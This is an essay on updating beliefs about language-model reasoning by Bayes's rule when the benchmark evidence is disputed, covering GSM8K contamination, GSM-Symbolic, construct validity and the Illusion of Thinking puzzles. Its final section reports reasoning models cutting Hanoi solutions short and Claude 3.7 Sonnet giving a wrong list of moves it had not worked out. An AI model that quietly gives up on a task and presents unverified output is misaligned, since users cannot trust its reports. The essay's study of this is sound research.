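# How to Revise Beliefs about AI Reasoning When the Benchmark Evidence Is Disputed

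## How a test result should change a belief

A benchmark is a standard set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to measure what artificial intelligence systems can do, especially large language models. These programs learn from huge collections of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and they write answers by repeating that prediction. Language models now score highly on many tests of mathematics, programming and logic, but specialists disagree about what the scores mean. Some think the models have learned general methods for solving problems, while others think they mostly rework solutions from their training text. Both camps cite benchmark results, sometimes the same ones, and several well-known tests have turned out to contain errors.

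Bayes's rule, from probability theory, specifies how much a piece of evidence should change the beliefs of a person who is unsure between two accounts. It cannot settle the dispute alone, because people must supply some of its inputs by judgement, but people who use it must identify which input they disagree about.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems briefly, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, often at great length, before it answers. The harness is the software around a model during a test: its prompts,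 tools, memory and number of attempts.

A benchmark is contaminated when its problems or their answers appear in a model's training data. Bean and colleagues consider this likely even when developers act in good faith. They also describe a slower form of contamination, in which a field spends years trying to raise its score on one test and keeps the techniques that suit that test. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which researchers once tried out new methods, is now saturated. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) put current accuracy on it at about 99.87% in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*.

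### Two claims about reasoning

The transfer claim is that a given generation of models solves multi-step problems by methods that also work on problems unlike those in training. The resemblance claim is that their success depends mainly on how closely a problem resembles the training data.

Suppose a model solves a school problem, and someone then changes the names and numbers, adds an irrelevant sentence, or doubles the number of steps. Under the transfer claim, the new names should make almost no difference. Extra steps should lower accuracy only because small slips add up, though they can add up quickly. A solver that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes fifty steps without a slip only about 60% of the time. Under the resemblance claim, accuracy should drop when the wording becomes unusual, even if the problem is no harder, and drop sharply on kinds of problem that are rare in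 the training data. Both claims predict success on a standard problem of a common type.

Pattern matching and step-by-step reasoning are two ends of a scale, and a real model may sit between them. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) argues that a model's place on the scale depends on how much of the preceding text it needs to choose its next token. A model that needs only a short stretch can learn single steps and combine them in orders it has never seen, while one that needs a long stretch behaves more like a system that matches whole problems to whole answers. In the paper's experiments with networks trained on artificial data, some networks saw as little as a hundred-billionth of the possible solution paths and could still produce over 95% of them. Such a network fits both descriptions in part, because it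 learned every step from examples but produces solutions that were in none of them.

In the same work, Nadgir and colleagues trained versions of a small language model to solve equations. One version wrote down the current equation after every operation, which made it more accurate with fewer training examples and made its working more faithful to its answers. It was also more fragile. When the experimenters replaced operations in the working with random ones, with probability 0.2, this version reached 333 correct answers, compared with 473 for a version that never wrote down the current equation. The experimenters disturbed the working rather than the problem, so the result does not carry over directly to reworded test questions. Still, the more step-by-step solver broke more easily, so fragility alone does not prove the resemblance claim.

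Both claims may also be wrong. A model might have methods that carry over within mathematics but nowhere else, or its score might come from a calculator in the harness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that if a list of hypotheses may be incomplete, a probability calculated by comparing only those hypotheses is an upper limit. As an illustration, suppose that comparing the two claims alone gives 0.8 to transfer and 0.2 to resemblance. If the reader reserves 0.25 for other explanations, these probabilities fall to 0.6 and 0.15, but their ratio stays at 4.

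Each claim also needs a date. Developers replace their models every few months, so "language models cannot reason" refers to different models over time. A failure in 2024 is evidence about the transfer claim for 2024 models. Applying it to later models requires a further assumption about how much they have changed.

### Bayes's rule in odds form

A credence is the probability that a person gives to a claim. The odds are the credence in a claim divided by the credence in its rival; prior odds come before the new evidence and posterior odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how probable the result is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival is true. With these terms the rule, as in Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, is one multiplication:

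posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader has credence 0.25 in the transfer claim for this year's models and 0.75 in the resemblance claim, so the prior odds are 1 to 3. All numbers in this worked case are assumed for illustration. Researchers write a set of new problems, keep them off the internet, and find that a model solves most of them. The reader judges that this result had a probability of 0.6 if the transfer claim is true and 0.2 if the resemblance claim is true. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3. Multiplying the prior odds by 3 gives posterior odds of 1 to 1, so the reader's credence in transfer rises to 0.5. A second reader, who began with credence 0.75 in transfer and accepts the same ratio, moves from odds of 3 to 1 to odds of 9 to 1, which is a credence of 0.9.

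The two readers still disagree, but the pass raised their odds by the same factor. If the model had failed, the ratio would have been 0.4 divided by 0.8, and the first reader's probability would have dropped from 0.25 to about 0.14. Anyone who would raise their probability after a pass must lower it after a failure, and the two possible changes, weighted by how likely that person thought each result was before the test, add up to zero.

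People often object that prior odds are arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests using a range when a single figure would be too precise. Multiplying prior odds between 1 to 9 and 1 to 1 by an assumed likelihood ratio of 20 gives credences between 0.69 and 0.95. That range is wide, but the claim is more likely true than false throughout it.

The likelihoods are the harder input to estimate. Physicists can sometimes calculate them, as in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. General relativity implies that the sun deflects passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds. Newton's theory, if light has gravitational mass, implies half that, 0.875. During the eclipse of 1919, Arthur Eddington's group measured 1.61, with an error of 0.31. If such errors follow the normal curve, that reading is about 15 times as probable under relativity as under Newton's theory. No one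 has such an error curve for the transfer claim, so the 0.6 and 0.2 above are judgements, and much of the argument over AI reasoning is about numbers like them.

### Tests that are too easy or too hard

If a result is as probable under the claim as under its rival, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however impressive the result looks. Suppose a model solves a textbook exercise that thousands of web pages explain, and this outcome has a probability of 0.95 under both the transfer claim and its rival. Someone who doubted the transfer claim has no reason to doubt it less.

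Difficulty matters for the same reason. *A benchmark is a sensor*, by Ihle and Bynke, compares a benchmark to a sensor that works only within a certain range. Models below that range fail almost everything and models above it pass almost everything, so the score doesn't show differences between models in either group. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, expresses this idea mathematically. It assigns each model one number for capability, and each benchmark one number for difficulty and another for how quickly it saturates. Because scores must stay between 0% and 100%, the curve linking capability to score is S-shaped, flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

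In Ihle and Bynke's toy model, a score of 50% on a very hard mathematics test fixes an AI model's place on a general capability scale to within about 0.75 points, while a score of 95% fixes it only to within about 4. They advise against trusting the exact curves, because the toy model assumes the same amount of noise everywhere and that assumption fits worst at the ends. But only the general shape matters here. Where a curve is flat, models of quite different ability get nearly the same score, so that score is nearly equally probable under rival accounts of a model.

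A failure on a test far beyond a model's reach is uninformative because everybody expected it, but a pass would be startling. If we assume that a pass has a probability of 0.01 under the transfer claim and 0.0001 under the resemblance claim, the likelihood ratio is 100. But people should ask whether something was wrong with the test before they multiply their odds by 100.

### When the test itself may be faulty

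A result bears on a claim about a model only if some auxiliary assumptions hold: the problems have solutions, the grading is correct, the answers have not leaked, and the model had enough room to write its answer. Call the test valid if all of them hold, and let v be the probability that it is. For a valid test, let a be the chance of a pass under the claim and b the chance under the rival. Let c be the chance of a pass if the test is invalid. The outcome of an invalid test has nothing to do with which account is true, so c is the same under both.

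If the claim is true, a pass can come about in two ways. The test is valid and the model passes it, which has probability v × a, or the test is invalid and the model passes anyway, which has probability (1 − v) × c. The two add up to va + (1 − v)c. The same reasoning under the rival gives vb + (1 − v)c. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of a pass:

(va + (1 − v)c) / (vb + (1 − v)c)

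The term (1 − v)c appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the ratio gets closer to 1 as the term grows. With the illustrative values a = 0.8, b = 0.1 and c = 0.7, the ratio is 8 when the test is certainly valid. A one-in-ten chance of a fault (v = 0.9) lowers it by over a third, to 4.9, and at v = 0.5 it is only 1.9.

The formula comes from Bovens and Hartmann's (2002) *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, which models scientific instruments in general. In the model, an instrument either always reports the truth or behaves like a randomiser, and the experimenter does not know which. In their example, the hypothesis and the instrument's reliability each start with a probability of 1/2, the randomiser gives a positive report half the time, and the effect under test has a probability of 3/4 if the hypothesis is true and 1/4 if it is false. One positive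 report raises the probability of the hypothesis to 5/8. If the instrument were known to be perfectly reliable, the same report would raise it to 3/4.

For benchmarks, it matters a great deal which fault one suspects, because leaked answers make c high, while unsolvable problems or a wrong answer key make it low. The table keeps a = 0.8 and b = 0.1, sets c at 0.7 for a leak and 0.05 for broken problems, and gives the likelihood ratio for both passes and failures. All the inputs are illustrative.

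| Probability that the test is valid | Pass, suspected leak | Failure, suspected leak | Pass, suspected broken problems | Failure, suspected broken problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8.0 | 0.22 | 8.0 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 4.9 | 0.25 | 7.6 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.42 | 5.7 | 0.62 |

If a test's answers may have leaked into a model's training data, a pass is the result that loses most of its value as evidence. A failure keeps much of its value, because the model failed even though it may have seen the answers. Failures mainly lose value when the test problems themselves may be faulty. Sceptics of AI reasoning tend to raise the first concern and believers the second. Both concerns are legitimate, but neither is a general reason to ignore a benchmark.

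A small doubt about a test's validity can greatly weaken the evidence from a surprising pass like the one discussed earlier. With a = 0.01, b = 0.0001, v = 0.95 and c = 0.2, the likelihood ratio falls from 100 to about 1.9. When success on a valid test is very improbable under either account, a leak can become the leading explanation even if it was unlikely beforehand.

A pass also changes v, the trust a person places in the test. That trust falls if a pass was more likely on an invalid test than on a valid one, and how likely it was on a valid one depends on what the person already believed about the model. Suppose again that a = 0.8, b = 0.1, c = 0.7 and v = 0.9. After a pass, the trust of a sceptic with credence 0.1 in the transfer claim drops from 0.9 to 0.69, while that of a believer with credence 0.9 stays at about 0.9. So two people can correctly apply the same formula to the same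 result and reach different opinions of the benchmark.

The same pass also multiplies the sceptic's odds on transfer by 4.9, which raises the credence from 0.1 to 0.35. A sceptic who responds to a pass by distrusting the test but keeps the credence at 0.1 has made an arithmetical mistake. Believers can make the corresponding mistake after a failure. If a believer sees a failure and suspects broken problems (c = 0.05, v = 0.9), trust in the test falls to 0.72, but the credence in transfer also has to fall, from 0.9 to 0.73.

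People may still be tempted to pick whichever auxiliary assumption suits their side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that auxiliary assumptions are also open to evidence, so people should use the best-supported ones. For a benchmark, that evidence is usually easy to describe but tedious to collect. Competent people can attempt the problems, another grader can check the answer key, and somebody can write new problems of the same kind to see whether the model scores about as well on them.

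### What the test is a test of

A benchmark can be free of leaks and errors and still fail to measure reasoning. Psychologists faced this problem long ago with traits such as personality, which no one can observe directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats the abilities of language models as constructs, the social scientists' term for theoretical quantities that nobody can measure the way they measure height. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

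One way to check whether a test measures mathematical reasoning is to see whether its scores correlate with scores on other tests of mathematical reasoning (convergent validity), and less closely with scores on tests of unrelated abilities (discriminant validity). Another way is to examine what other skills its problems require. GSM8K requires reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as logic, so a model could lose marks through a weakness in any of the three.

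Many benchmark designers do not show that their benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the articles in their review offered evidence for their benchmark's construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Among the articles that defined what they were measuring, nearly half used a contested definition.

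Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt an argument-based account of validity from educational testing. They prefer to assess the validity of each conclusion drawn from a test's scores, since on this account a conclusion can be more or less well supported but no test is valid in general. Supporting a conclusion takes four steps: state the intended conclusion, list the conditions under which it would follow from the scores, gather evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

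Freiesleben and Zezulka use the example of ImageNet, a large test of image recognition. Other researchers rebuilt it with new pictures collected the same way, and models scored about 11% to 14% worse on the copy, though their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better at classifying images, but not about how often a model will be right on images in general.

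The inference from a score to the transfer claim has four steps. It goes from the score to the expected score on fresh problems of the same kind, then to other tests of reasoning, then to reasoning as a task, and finally to a hidden property, the method the model uses to get its answers. Freiesleben and Zezulka say the last step requires a theory of that property, and they doubt that anyone has a good one for language models. Following the measurement theorist Michael Kane, they compare the steps to the spans of a bridge, which can collapse if any one of them fails.

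This gives v a more exact meaning. It is the probability that every span holds for the conclusion in question, so one test can have a high v for "solves grade-school word problems" and a low one for "reasons". If four spans each hold with probability 0.9, independently of one another, then v is 0.66, and with the earlier values of a, b and c a pass has a ratio of 2.5 where it would otherwise have had 8. (The four probabilities are again only an illustration.)

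### Three preconditions for updating

This arithmetic requires a person to reason as if each hypothesis were true, including the one that seems wrong. A sceptic has to suppose for a while that the transfer claim is true and work out which problems such a model would still get wrong, what its mistakes would look like, and how it would do with twice as many steps. A believer has to do the same for the resemblance claim. People who skip this tend to produce likelihoods that only restate their priors.

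The hypotheses must also be concrete enough to give each result a definite probability. "It is all pattern matching" is not yet concrete enough if its holder would say the same after a pass and after a failure. The same is true of "it really understands". Until each side has said which scores it would find surprising, the likelihood ratio can't be calculated, and a vague sense of having updated in some direction can easily mislead.

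Finally, treating dependent results as independent counts some of the evidence twice. Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if, under each hypothesis, knowing one result doesn't change the probability of the next. Three passes with a ratio of 3 each would then give a combined ratio of 27. But if the tests are so similar that a model that passes one will almost surely pass the others, the combined ratio is little more than 3, so correlated benchmarks need a calculation that accounts for the correlation.

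Test results can also depend on each other because they share a fault, and a second positive result can then lower the credence that the first one raised. Bovens and Hartmann show this for a single instrument of doubtful reliability that tests two different consequences of a hypothesis. Suppose, for illustration, that the instrument has a 0.3 chance of being reliable and gives a positive report 90% of the time if it is not, while each consequence has a probability of 0.3 under the hypothesis and 0.1 otherwise. One positive report has a likelihood ratio of 1.09, but two together have a ratio of 1.04, because two positive reports from such an instrument are mainly a sign that it reports positively whatever the facts. With two independent instruments in the same model, the second positive report always raises the credence further.

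## School arithmetic problems and the suspicion of memorised answers

In 2021 OpenAI released GSM8K, the set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems mentioned above. The problems need only the four basic operations of arithmetic, but usually take several steps. In one, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the solver must work out how many pages he writes in a year. By June 2024 the reported scores of the best language models were above 95%.

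Anyone can download GSM8K, so a model that scores 95% may have memorised some of the answers during training. The same doubt applies to other public tests, including coding tests such as SWE-bench. Even without memorising answers, a model that trains on example problems from a test can learn that test's statistical regularities and score higher without reasoning any better in general, as Fodor pointed out in *Line Goes Up?* (2025).

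This makes a high score weak evidence for the transfer claim. Suppose a reader gives a high GSM8K score a probability of 0.9 if the transfer claim is true, and 0.7 if the resemblance claim is true and the problems have leaked. (These figures, like all the likelihoods and credences below, are illustrative.) The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.7, or about 1.3, so a credence of 0.25 in the transfer claim rises only to 0.30.

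### New problems of the same kind

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested for memorised answers with a set of new problems called GSM1k, which they kept private. The team worked at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. They showed human writers three GSM8K problems and asked for new ones of similar difficulty, written without help from language models. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. This left 1,419 of 2,108 problems. After a further audit, and more cuts to make the answers about as large as GSM8K's, 1,205 remained.

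A lower score on GSM1k would be little evidence of memorisation if its problems were harder. To check, Zhang and colleagues showed people four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, and rewarded them for finding the odd one out. People picked correctly 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems in fifteen minutes. Two older language models, trained on data from before GSM8K existed, also did about equally well on both sets.

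Some newer models were up to 8% less accurate on the new problems than on GSM8K. Accuracy fell for nearly every version of Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models, but little or not at all for the leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had memorised part of it, although the relation was loose (a squared rank correlation of 0.36). Even the models whose accuracy fell had learned something general. Phi-2, a small model, lost 6% but still solved over half of the new problems.

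The leading models' scores may have stayed steady because the models could solve such problems whether or not they had been trained on GSM8K, or because their developers had kept it out of the training data. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the first explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not fall, and they think it unlikely that the company had removed GSM8K from the training data for its largest model alone.

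Suppose that a model with a high GSM8K score has a 0.8 chance of showing no fall on fresh problems if the transfer claim is true, and a 0.2 chance if the resemblance claim is true and problems have leaked. The likelihood ratio of no fall is then 4, which raises the reader's credence in the transfer claim from 0.30 to 0.63. A fall would have a ratio of 1/4 and lower it to 0.10. The result on fresh problems is stronger evidence than the GSM8K score because the two claims lead to different predictions about it. Memorised answers help a model with GSM8K but not with GSM1k, while a general method works on both.

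The ratio of 4 applies only to the version of the resemblance claim in which models memorised leaked answers. A model that matched each problem to a familiar type would also do well on GSM1k, because people could hardly tell the two sets apart. If such a model had a 0.7 chance of showing no fall, the ratio against that version would be only about 1.1. If a reader divides the resemblance claim equally between leaked answers and familiar types, the chance of no fall is the average of 0.2 and 0.7, which gives a ratio of 1.8. GSM1k is good evidence that the leading models of 2024 did not depend on memorised answers, but much weaker evidence about how they solved the problems.

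### The same problems with new names and numbers

Later in 2024, researchers at Apple altered existing GSM8K problems instead. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of them into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 questions, and tested 25 models on them.

According to Fodor's summary, these changes lowered accuracy by between 1 and 9 percentage points. Mirzadeh and colleagues also added a statement to each question that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer, and accuracy fell by up to 65 points. OpenAI's GPT-4o dropped from 94.9% to 63.0%. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, dropped 17 points, about half as much. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models do not perform formal reasoning.

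### How much of the fall was noise

A model's score on a test depends partly on luck. If the model answers each question correctly with probability p, and the answers are independent, the standard error of its score on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 100 questions at 90% accuracy, this is √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, or 3 points, so a model with a true accuracy of 90% will usually score between 84% and 96%. On the 1,205 problems of GSM1k, the standard error is only 0.9 points, so luck is a poor explanation for a fall of 8%. GSM-Symbolic has far more questions than GSM1k, but its results are compared with a score on only the 100 original questions.

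In a late 2024 critique, *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov applied this reasoning to the Apple results. Mirzadeh and colleagues had highlighted how much accuracy varied between the 50 sets of altered questions. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, solved 74% of the original questions and between about 69% and 81% of the altered ones, depending on the set. At 74% accuracy the standard error is 4.4 points, so this spread is no wider than chance would produce.

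Ivanova and colleagues then tested whether each model's accuracy differed between the original and altered questions. They found no statistically significant difference for 21 of the 25 models. Three did significantly worse on the altered questions and one did significantly better. There was some sign of a general decline. In two selections of seven models, which left out closely related models, a difference as large as the observed one would arise by chance 4.7% and 7.8% of the time.

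Ivanova and colleagues also proposed that any real fall in accuracy could come from larger numbers rather than contamination. In the Apple paper's example, the original problem has 62 toys, while the altered versions have between 100 and 500. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would do all three sums correctly 86.6% of the time with numbers like the original ones, and 82.1% of the time with the larger ones. That difference of 4.5 points is close to the model's whole fall of 5.9 points on GSM-Symbolic. The estimate comes from one template, and the same calculation gave only 0.8 points for Llama 3 8B. Still, failing to carry a digit in a correctly set-up sum is a different kind of mistake from misunderstanding the problem.

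The lack of a significant difference does not rule out a fall, since the test may have been too small to detect one. Ivanova and colleagues also had only each model's totals, so they had to treat all its answers as independent, even though a model that cannot solve one version of a problem will probably fail most of the other 49.

Hierarchical models deal with both difficulties. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a general framework of this kind from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. A simple hierarchical model for GSM-Symbolic would be:

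log-odds of a correct answer = baseline + effect of rewording + easiness of the template

The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The aim is to estimate the effect of rewording. Some templates are easier than others, but the statistical model assumes that their easiness values come from a common distribution, so results on 99 templates also inform the estimate for the hundredth. Statisticians call this partial pooling. In a simplified example, suppose that average accuracy across templates is 90% and that this average is given the same weight as ten answers. If a language model then fails one template twice in two attempts, its raw accuracy on that template is 0%, but the pooled estimate is 9/12, or 75%. After 50 failures in 50 attempts, the estimate would be 9/60, or 15%.

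Because HiBayES is also Bayesian, it gives a probability distribution for every effect, at the level of single questions, topics or whole tests. A narrow distribution around zero would be evidence that rewording makes no difference, which a statistically insignificant result cannot provide. The method works with fewer than 20 results per test, which helps when a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. But users have to choose prior distributions and check carefully that the calculation has worked.

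Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, fitted a model like the one above, but without Bayesian priors, to new runs of 20 of the original language models. Rewording had a significant effect on eight of them. Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the altered questions contain larger numbers than the originals. To account for this, they added the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in a question, so that 20 and 300 together count for 3.8. The effect of rewording was then no longer significant for four of the eight. Learned patterns were the only explanation they found for just two models' results. All 20 models were small and none was recent, so the result corrects what was reported about models in 2024 but does not extend to later ones.

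A fall of a few points on GSM-Symbolic is therefore almost as likely under the transfer claim as under the resemblance claim, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Someone who became much more sceptical because of it should reverse most of that change.

### Irrelevant clauses

Ivanova and colleagues found that every model did significantly worse when the questions included irrelevant statements. Noise cannot explain this drop, and they considered it the most interesting part of the Apple study for the debate about reasoning.

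Fodor uses results like these to argue more generally that a benchmark score is informative only if it predicts performance on related tasks, and that it loses this value once developers use the benchmark as a target. He adds that a task that requires intelligence in a person may not require it in a machine, as chess programs showed. Altered problems are a better test because they keep a problem's structure and change its surface details. A system that has learned the structure should still solve them, while one that relies on surface details may fail.

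One of Fodor's examples concerns BERT, an early language model. Researchers generated logic problems by two methods, and people could not tell the results apart. BERT was almost perfect on problems from the method that had produced its training data, but close to chance on the harder problems from the other. Fodor also suspected that reasoning models imitate steps from their training data, although he acknowledged in February 2025 that they were too new to have had much independent testing.

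Fodor is right to look at how models perform on fresh or altered problems, but a sceptic who accepts the argument also has to count the cases where a model keeps its score, as the leading models did on GSM1k.

A common reply is that people also make mistakes when a problem includes an irrelevant clause. Suppose a large drop in accuracy has a probability of 0.2 under the transfer claim and 0.8 under the resemblance claim, a likelihood ratio of 0.25. If people who can reason well also make these mistakes, 0.2 is too low. At 0.6, the ratio would be 0.75, and the drop would be weak evidence against the transfer claim.

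Supporting that higher figure would require data on how often people fail the same questions. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) offers only an anecdote about a related kind of mistake. It reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro regularly failed one GSM8K question, something of a trick question that people get wrong too. Fodor responds to the comparison by arguing that people make such mistakes through inattention or limited working memory, while models make them because they never learned the structure of the problem. Counting human errors would not settle this, because both causes can lead to the same wrong answer.

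The clauses themselves may also be at fault. Apple did not release the questions that contained them, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new ones in the same style. On the 945 usable questions, accuracy fell about as much as in the Apple study. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant. It accepted a bulk discount that did not apply to the quantity in the question, but rejected a remark that some items had cost €12 each the month before, since a reader might think either price was the right one. Only 117 questions passed. On these, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero.

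The GPT-4o in this re-test was a version from August 2024, so an improved model does not explain why the fall disappeared. Models seem to have often used the extra information because it might have mattered. The formula for a doubtful test gives the effect on the evidence. The chances of a large fall on fair questions remain 0.2 and 0.8, and the assumed chance is 0.9 under both claims if the clauses are ambiguous. With a 0.5 probability that Apple's questions were fair, the likelihood ratio of the fall is 0.65, compared with 0.25 if they were certainly fair.

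The audit has a weakness too, because a language model decided which clauses were ambiguous. It may have rejected exactly those that cause language models to make mistakes, and so removed difficult questions along with unfair ones. Claude Opus served as a second auditor and often disagreed with GPT-5.5. One of the two kept 12% of the questions and the other 36%, although the fall in accuracy was close to zero with either selection. Human judges could check this fairly easily. The small sample is less of a problem. At 95% accuracy, 117 questions give a standard error of 2 points, which could hide a small fall but not one of 30 points.

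### Fresh problems and invented languages

By May 2026, Epoch AI considered many classic text-only tests of reasoning saturated. Another high score on such a test has a likelihood ratio closer to 1 than the 1.3 above. Some researchers have turned to tasks that a model cannot have seen.

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) generates new problems for every test. Each of its 44 tasks has more than 10¹⁵ possible problems, so even a model trained on 10¹² of them would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of having seen a given new problem. A program checks that each problem has a solution, and the test excludes problems whose solutions are too long for the model to write out. On the hardest tasks, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56.21% and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B 27.16%. Access to tools also affected the results, as GPT-5's overall accuracy was 16.81% lower without them.

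These results rule out memorised answers as an explanation for the successes. They are less informative about transfer, because the tasks include Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle Apple researchers later used to study reasoning models. The individual problems are new, but the internet is full of explanations of how to solve such puzzles. Accuracy also fell sharply as problems became more complex, which both claims predict.

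In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested models on tasks further from the training data. They described invented languages to several models in ordinary English, without examples, and chose rules that conflict with familiar patterns. In one experiment, they gave GPT-4o a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. When they asked for an ordinary English story, these pairs made up about 0.2% of the letter pairs in its typical answer. When they presented the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language, the share was 57%. Both prompts contained the same letter pairs, so the model was responding to the instructions.

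The hardest experiments were translations that required about 15 rules at once. Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, sometimes produced exactly the right translation when it wrote out its reasoning first. In the least familiar task, which had about 17 rules, the correct answer consisted mainly of digits and punctuation and shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median similarity between Qwen's answers and the correct one was 0.65. It was 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0 for OLMo and Llama, the two weakest models. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers, and found only one of them, in unrelated contexts.

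They present the successes as proof that these models have some capacity for abstraction, and do not claim human-like understanding. They argue against the view that language models only reproduce surface statistics, such as which words tend to occur together. If an exact translation has a probability of 0.3 under the transfer claim and 0.001 under the surface-statistics view, the likelihood ratio is 300. The more modest resemblance claim allows for some success on unfamiliar tasks. If the same translation has a probability of 0.1 under that claim, the ratio is only 3. The resemblance claim also predicts the steep decline on the least familiar task, but that task had more rules too, so some of the decline may have come from added difficulty.

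## The "Illusion of Thinking" puzzles and the dispute over why models failed

Harder problems are often also longer and less familiar, as the invented languages were, so it can be difficult to tell why accuracy falls. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tried to change only the size of a problem by giving reasoning models four puzzles whose rules stay almost the same as the puzzles grow. They distrusted ordinary mathematics tests, partly because models did worse on the 2025 AIME, an American school competition, than on the 2024 one, while people did better on the 2025 one. This suggested that the older problems had leaked into the training data.

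The best known of the four puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks ordered by size. The solver moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line swap sides by sliding or jumping forwards, which takes 24 moves with four of each colour. In River Crossing, several actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

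Shojaee and colleagues ran each model 25 times on each size of each puzzle and let it write up to 64,000 tokens. A program then replayed the moves. If any move was illegal, the whole attempt failed, but a Hanoi solution didn't have to be the shortest possible.

On small puzzles, reasoning models did no better than versions of the same models that answered without long reasoning, but they did better on medium-sized ones. Beyond a certain size, which varied with the model and the puzzle, both kinds scored close to zero. On Hanoi the collapse began at seven or eight disks. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they started to write less, even though they had plenty of tokens left. When Shojaee and colleagues put an algorithm for solving the puzzle in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same size. The researchers concluded that these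 models had not developed general problem-solving abilities, and that current methods might be meeting a fundamental barrier.

### Objections to the test and Apple's replies

One common objection was that the models reached their token limit. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimated that a Hanoi move takes about ten tokens. At that rate, a twelve-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens, and a thirteen-disk solution exceeds the limit at about 82,000. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, assumed eight tokens per move and also put the limit at about thirteen disks. The failures Apple reported began at seven or eight disks, although Khan and colleagues wrote that their estimate matched them. At ten tokens per move, an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens, which fits easily within the limit even with the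 10,000 to 20,000 tokens of reasoning that Khan and colleagues add for moderately complex puzzles.

Shojaee and colleagues made the same point in their revised paper. They added that the models usually made their first wrong move early, around move 40 or 50 with eight disks and around move 100 with ten. They also dropped all Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks.

Lawsen accepted that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggested instead that the models stop early to avoid a very long answer. In a transcript posted online, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, which tests AI systems, found something similar when he repeated the Hanoi experiment in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025). From nine disks on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm,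 and then produced a wrong list of moves without working it out. Chan saw the shorter reasoning as a sign of good judgement. His explanation fits the failures at nine disks or more, but not those at seven and eight. Apple's replies do not address this explanation. Shojaee and colleagues stress that the models had tokens to spare, but that would also be true if the models had chosen to stop early.

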